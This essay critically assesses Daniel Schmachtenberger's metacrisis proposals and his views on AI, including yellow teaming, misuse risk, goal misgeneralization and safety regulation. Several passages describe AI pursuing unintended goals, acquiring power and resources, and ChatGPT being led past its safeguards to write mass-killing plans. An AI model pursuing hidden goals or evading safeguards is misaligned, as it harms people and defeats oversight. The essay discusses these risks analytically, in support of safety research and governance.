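Schmachtenberger has said that the answer is "a whole ecosystem of solutions", each designed to avoid creating problems in another area. Critics find this frustratingly general, and his talks can reinforce that impression. The second part of *In Search of the Third Attractor*, his talk for Rebel Wisdom, has eleven chapters, most of them about power, technology and social structure. The chapter on education, perhaps the nearest to a programme, lasts about eleven minutes. When Schmachtenberger discussed *Development in Progress* on The Great Simplification (2024), Hagens told listeners that the episode had raised more questions than it answered.

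That conversation nevertheless contains a fairly precise idea. Using a resource more efficiently often increases its total use, because it makes the resource cheaper. This is known as the Jevons paradox. Schmachtenberger says that peoples of the Pacific Northwast avoided it when they improved their fishing hooks and lines, because their rules required them to spend less time fishing rather than catch more fish. He concludes that efficiency saves resources only when a law requires the savings. A modern government could apply this by pairing better equipment with a limit on the total catch, and could then count the fish to see whether it worked.

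The Consilience Project sets out its own proposals at some length:

- Before inventing anything, designers should ask whether the problem needs solving, try to remove its cause, and look for an existing technology that would do.
- If they still need something new, they should put it through "yellow teaming", a study of the harm it might do elsewhere. (Red teaming, the older practice, looks for ways in which a plan could fail.)
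- For the most dangerous technologies, including AI and synthetic biology, regulators should require developers to demonstrate safety before release.
- Designers should prefer changes that meet several needs at once, as regenerative farming is supposed to do for soil, health and wildlife.

The team adds a list of legal reforms, such as limits on lobbying and laws that hold manufacturers responsible for their products after use. Schmachtenberger's circle therefore does offer proposals, and the better criticism is that they are much more modest in scope than the diagnosis. Most could appear in a government report, and several already exist in some form.

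The two organisations also differ in tone. In July 2024 the Consilience Project called humanity's challenges "enormous, but fundamentally tractable". Six months later the Civilization Research Institute wrote that "there is no known or suggested solution". The statements are compatible if the proposals are only first steps, but then supporters should not present them as an answer to the metacrisis.

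Schmachtenberger also cites Taiwan's digital democracy as a model. On its best-known platform, vTaiwan, people vote on one another's short statements, and software identifies those that win support across opposing groups. Resilience lists Uber and generative AI among the subjects vTaiwan has handled. In *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, Graham introduces Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, with the claim that trust in government rose from single digits to 70 per cent. That outcome is measurable, but the platform's contribution to it is unclear, because Taiwan also elected a president from a different party in 2016 and did unusually well in the first year of Covid. Taiwan also has a government that can carry out what its citizens agree on, whereas rival countries have no such authority above them.

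### Can anyone foresee side effects?

An obvious objection to yellow teaming is that the effects of a technology are hard to predict. The Consilience Project acknowledges this in a note to *Development in Progress*, citing the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. The dilemma is that people cannot easily foresee what a technology will do until it is in wide use, and by then they cannot easily change it. Zak Stein discussed the same difficulty with Jim Rutt in the project's *Ending Nihilistic Design*.

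The team's own examples show how hard it is to predict a technology's effects. *Technology is Not Values Neutral* argues that the plough changed religion, warfare and the standing of women, and accepts that the plough's first users could not have predicted any of this. It also says that how such design would work at scale "is still being explored". Yet *Development in Progress* suggests that yellow teaming could have produced a completely different kind of social media, which is easy to believe now that everyone knows what went wrong.

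A trial could test whether yellow teams predict harms better than ordinary risk reviews do. Researchers could recruit forty companies that are about to release new apps or consumer products, and randomly assign half to a yellow team and half to an ordinary risk review, with equal time and staff. Before release, each team would list the serious harms it expects within five years and give each a probability. After five years, assessors who do not know which team wrote which list would record what happened.

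If the yellow teams had foreseen half of the serious harms and the ordinary reviewers a quarter, with no more false alarms, that would be good evidence for the method. It would count against the method if the two did equally well, or if the yellow teams caught more only by predicting every harm imaginable. A company that heeds a warning may prevent the harm and so make the warning look like a false alarm, so the assessors should also compare the total harm done by the two groups of products. Five years would be too short to detect harms that emerge as slowly as those from lead, and nobody should test a potentially catastrophic product by releasing it and waiting.

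The researchers should also record how long each launch was delayed. By Schmachtenberger's reasoning, a company that stops to study its side effects falls behind one that doesn't. If yellow teaming worked but delayed launches by a year, few companies would keep doing it voluntarily, and its value would depend on whether regulators could require it of all of them.

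## Does he neglect technical alignment and specific AI threats?

The Consilience Project wants developers to demonstrate that AI is safe before they release it, but nobody yet knows how to do that for the most advanced systems. Doing so requires, in part, technical alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Critics say Schmachtenberger neglects this research. They also say he rarely gives a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about, in enough detail for people to check the account and guard against the harm.

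Professional alignment researchers have published little about Schmachtenberger. These objections come mostly from people who discuss AI safety online, some of whom used to be more sympathetic to his circle. But his own extensive comments on AI are the best evidence on the charge. His long conversation with Hagens in May 2023 was about AI. In July 2024, Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2024) discussed AI and the environment, and spent about half an hour on the AI race, weapons and surveillance before returning to the climate.

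### What he says about AI

Schmachtenberger is most concrete about misuse. In the 2023 conversation with Hagens, he says people who want to commit mass violence have often lacked the skill to build advanced weapons or organise others, which has protected everyone else. AI could supply that skill. Software that helps to find cancer treatments might also help someone design a pathogen, and software that finds drugs might find poisons.

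Urbina and colleagues tested the claim about poisons in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They took a program that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it look for them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these molecules, and turning a design into a weapon still takes much more work. Schmachtenberger doesn't say which parts of that work AI would also make easier.

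Schmachtenberger had earlier said that every competing AI developer can believe he is the careful one. In the 2024 conversation, he goes further and calls this the most extreme motivated reasoning he has seen. He says no developer proposes helping a better-qualified rival to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to pursue almost any goal: "Nobody makes that argument." OpenAI's 2018 charter did make it, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to assist it. Such a promise is easy to make, but it shows that "nobody" was too strong.

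He also argues that AI speeds up harms already under way. Oil companies use it to interpret seismic records, which makes exploration cheaper. Governments have long been able to collect people's messages but could not read them all, and now software can. AI can also work out where someone is in a room from the way Wi-Fi signals bounce around it. Schmachtenberger fears that autocrats will no longer miss a rebellion planned in a basement, as they could in the past.

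These are specific mechanisms, though he sometimes overstates how far things have gone. He said that swarms of killer drones were filling the Taiwan Strait "now", but the American admiral who spoke of a "hellscape" there in 2024 was describing a plan in case China invaded.

Finally, he discusses AI that pursues goals nobody intended. A general system could become an agent in its own right and learn much faster than people. Energy and money would help with whatever it was trying to achieve, so it would have reason to acquire them. He relies on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known writers on such risks, for the next step in the argument. The system would use the atoms in living things for its own purposes without needing to hate anyone, much as people cut down redwoods because they want wood.

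Schmachtenberger does address the danger that most concerns alignment researchers. He says the world is moving towards building such a system far faster than towards making one safe. He also says he is not an AI expert, and sends listeners to Yudkowsky and to Robert Miles, who makes short videos explaining AI risk.

### Where the explanation stops

In 2023 Hagens asked Schmachtenberger whether anyone could program an AI for wisdom. He replied that this was the alignment question, began to distinguish narrow from general AI, and then moved on to misuse, markets and the environment. Much later he admitted that "we keep not quite getting to the whole construction". When he did get to it, he explained what a system with bad goals might do, but not how training could give it those goals.

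He had said earlier that an AI's goal is "whatever people code its goal to be", meaning its objective function, the score that training tries to improve. This leaves out one of the main problems in alignment. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its behaviour scores well, but several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training and so get the same score.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent had learned a different goal even though the researchers had rewarded the correct one.

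Schmachtenberger is better on another failure, people choosing the wrong goal. An AI told to raise GDP could do so through war and addiction. Adding inequality and carbon emissions to the target would help, but the system could still damage whatever the target left out. He argues that no list of measures can be complete, and that recognising what is missing takes wisdom. Alignment researchers worry about this too. But choosing measures more wisely would not have fixed the coin game, where the reward was already right. The researchers needed to vary the levels in training, test the agent on unfamiliar ones, or find out what its network had learned to track. The 2023 conversation includes no comparable way to detect a bad goal.

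To prevent such failures, Schmachtenberger sets a condition on the builders. He says that a group could make a safe superintelligence only if its own aim were "the thriving of all life in perpetuity", which rules out companies seeking profit and countries seeking advantage. He says that even such a group could only "possibly" succeed, and he is right to be cautious, because a charity that trained the same agent on the same levels would have got the same result.

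One difficulty is that Schmachtenberger applies the idea of alignment to whole societies. In *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a video with the former poker professional Liv Boeree, the 12-minute chapter titled "Misalignment" comes between chapters on capitalism and incentive pressures, before the chapters on AI. In the 2023 conversation, he says that companies, states and markets already form a superintelligence that runs on human beings.

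The comparison helps explain how a system can do harm that no one in it wants, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about a neural network. A company depends on employees who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and a court can make it hand over its emails. A model can answer questions about itself, but its answers may not describe what produced its behaviour.

Schmachtenberger forgets this in the 2024 conversation. He reports that his team got ChatGPT to write "very detailed plans" for killing everyone, and to estimate how intelligent it would be on an advanced quantum computer. Its answer was millions of times human intelligence. That estimate shows only what the chatbot would write. The plans show what its safeguards let through, but nobody had checked whether they would work.

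His account of chess has a similar weakness. He says that a Google system played itself a trillion times in three hours and then beat the best existing program "roughly 38–0". Google's DeepMind reported about 44 million training games over nine hours, followed by a match of 28 wins and 72 draws. His general point about the system's speed still holds, but he exaggerated the number of training games more than twenty-thousandfold, which matters to anyone trying to judge how such systems learn.

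### Proving that a model is safe

In 2024 Schmachtenberger argued that when a technology might do irreversible harm, and there is serious uncertainty about it, those who say it is safe should bear the burden of proof. There is a precedent in American law, which since 1938 has required drug companies to provide evidence of safety before they sell a new drug.

To meet such a rule, an AI company would need evidence of how its model behaves outside tests as well as in them. That would require tests that the model doesn't distinguish from ordinary use, or a way to infer its goals from its internal workings. Developing these methods is technical alignment work, or close to it. Without them, the rule would amount to a ban on the most powerful systems, with no agreed way to decide when to end it. Schmachtenberger might accept a long ban, since he thinks wisdom requires restraint. But if he wants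 the rule to let safe systems through, he needs alignment research more than his talks suggest.

The drug law also supports the critics who think it is easier to strengthen institutions that still work than to change the incentives of a whole society. Congress changed the rules for one industry without reforming the rest of capitalism. Schmachtenberger could answer that governments were not racing one another to build better medicines for their armies. They do want AI for military and economic advantage, so a strict national law might last only as long as rival countries had similar laws. That is a good argument for a treaty on AI, but a weaker one for the claim that civilisation must be rebuilt before anyone can make AI safe.

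### Is there enough time?

Critics often object that AGI may arrive within a few years, whereas cultures usually take generations to change. On this view, the metacrisis approach is like offering a low-fat diet to someone who needs a defibrillator.

Schmachtenberger agrees that time is short. Hagens asked him whether the public would be as powerless as gnats even if 95 per cent of people understood the risks. "Not yet. But very soon," he said, because surveillance and automated weapons will make resistance much harder. He thought so large a majority could still stop the race if it acted effectively. The objection is harder for him to dismiss because he believes there is a deadline but gives no timetable for his main remedy, which is to restructure institutions, economies and "civilizational structure" so that wisdom guides them.

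Sympathisers reply that AGI may take longer than many people in the field expect, so somebody should prepare for that case. This is reasonable, but it justifies only a modest effort to change culture, not moving people out of urgent technical work. Sympathisers also say that culture can change quickly. Fashions and slang do, but that doesn't show that governments can quickly come to trust their rivals.

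Their third answer is that AI itself could speed up the cultural change. It might do so by helping large groups find points of agreement, for example. But Schmachtenberger himself argues that AI amplifies whatever goals people and institutions already have. If he is right, AI will strengthen the competitive culture at least as fast as any alternative, unless something else restrains it first.

Governments can adopt laws and treaties faster than culture changes, and Schmachtenberger supports both. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, but governments signed the main treaty only in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. An AI treaty might come just as quickly after a frightening accident, if people were still able to respond.

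### Unequal threats and present harms

Another worry is that the word "metacrisis" puts every danger on the same level, when AI may be much more urgent than the rest. But Schmachtenberger describes the worst AGI scenarios as much worse than nuclear bombs, and says that AI in human hands accelerates all the other dangers. He gives no probabilities, though, and without at least rough ones nobody can decide where to put money and people.

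Suppose AI carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe this decade and two other dangers carry 1 per cent each. A reform that addressed their common cause and cut all three risks by a tenth would remove 1.2 percentage points of risk in total. A measure that cut only the AI risk by a fifth would remove 2 points. If the three risks were 4 per cent each, the broad reform would still remove 1.2 points, but the AI measure would remove only 0.8. Whether to address the common cause or AI alone therefore depends partly on how unequal the risks are.

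In the essay that criticised the long talks, Schneider makes almost the opposite complaint. He cites Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on AI bias, for the view that talk of future catastrophe hides the harm AI is doing now.

This criticism is only partly fair to Schmachtenberger. The 2024 conversation covers AI in military targeting, the water and electricity that data centres use, and the risk that data centres will price poor people out of electricity. But the 2023 conversation does not cover biased hiring software or mistaken facial recognition, the kind of harm Gebru is best known for studying. He tends to bring up present harms as early signs of a larger collapse, but someone who has lost a job or a loan because of faulty software needs a remedy whether or not civilisation is in danger.

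### Would solving alignment be enough?

Defenders of the metacrisis approach reply that technical success at one company would not stop its rivals from building unsafe systems. Three companies might adopt a new alignment method while a fourth skips it to save time. If the method was necessary, the fourth company's system could still cause a catastrophe. Even if every company used it, people could use well-aligned systems to cause harm.

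Some alignment supporters answer that the first well-aligned systems could help to contain a dangerous one. That depends on how far ahead the well-aligned systems are, and on whether defence is easier than attack. A better answer is that technical work can change the incentives. Competition will push companies to skip a safety method that delays a product by a year, but they have much less reason to skip one that delays it by only a week or makes the product better.

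Companies have adopted alignment research without a treaty before. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, working partly on alignment, trained AI systems by having people choose which of two attempts they preferred. The method later helped to make chatbots useful. But it also made them more profitable, which intensified the AI race, the kind of side effect Schmachtenberger warns about.

A more careful defence places his work in AI governance rather than technical alignment. Governance research includes government policy, rules for companies, training new researchers, and broad strategy, and the metacrisis approach belongs mostly to strategy. Criticising it for lacking alignment techniques is therefore a bit like criticising an arms-control expert for not designing reactors. This defence is fair up to a point, but an AI strategist still needs some technical knowledge, just as an arms-control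 expert has to know what inspectors can detect.

According to the same defence, the third attractor adds something useful because it puts equal weight on preventing authoritarian control and preventing catastrophe. Governance researchers already study races between companies and countries, but giving the authoritarian danger equal weight would affect how they design a treaty. For example, inspectors could enforce a limit on AI training by monitoring large data centres, which are few and use enormous amounts of power, instead of monitoring everyone's computer. That option would disappear if dangerous systems could run on ordinary laptops, so the strategy depends on a technical forecast.
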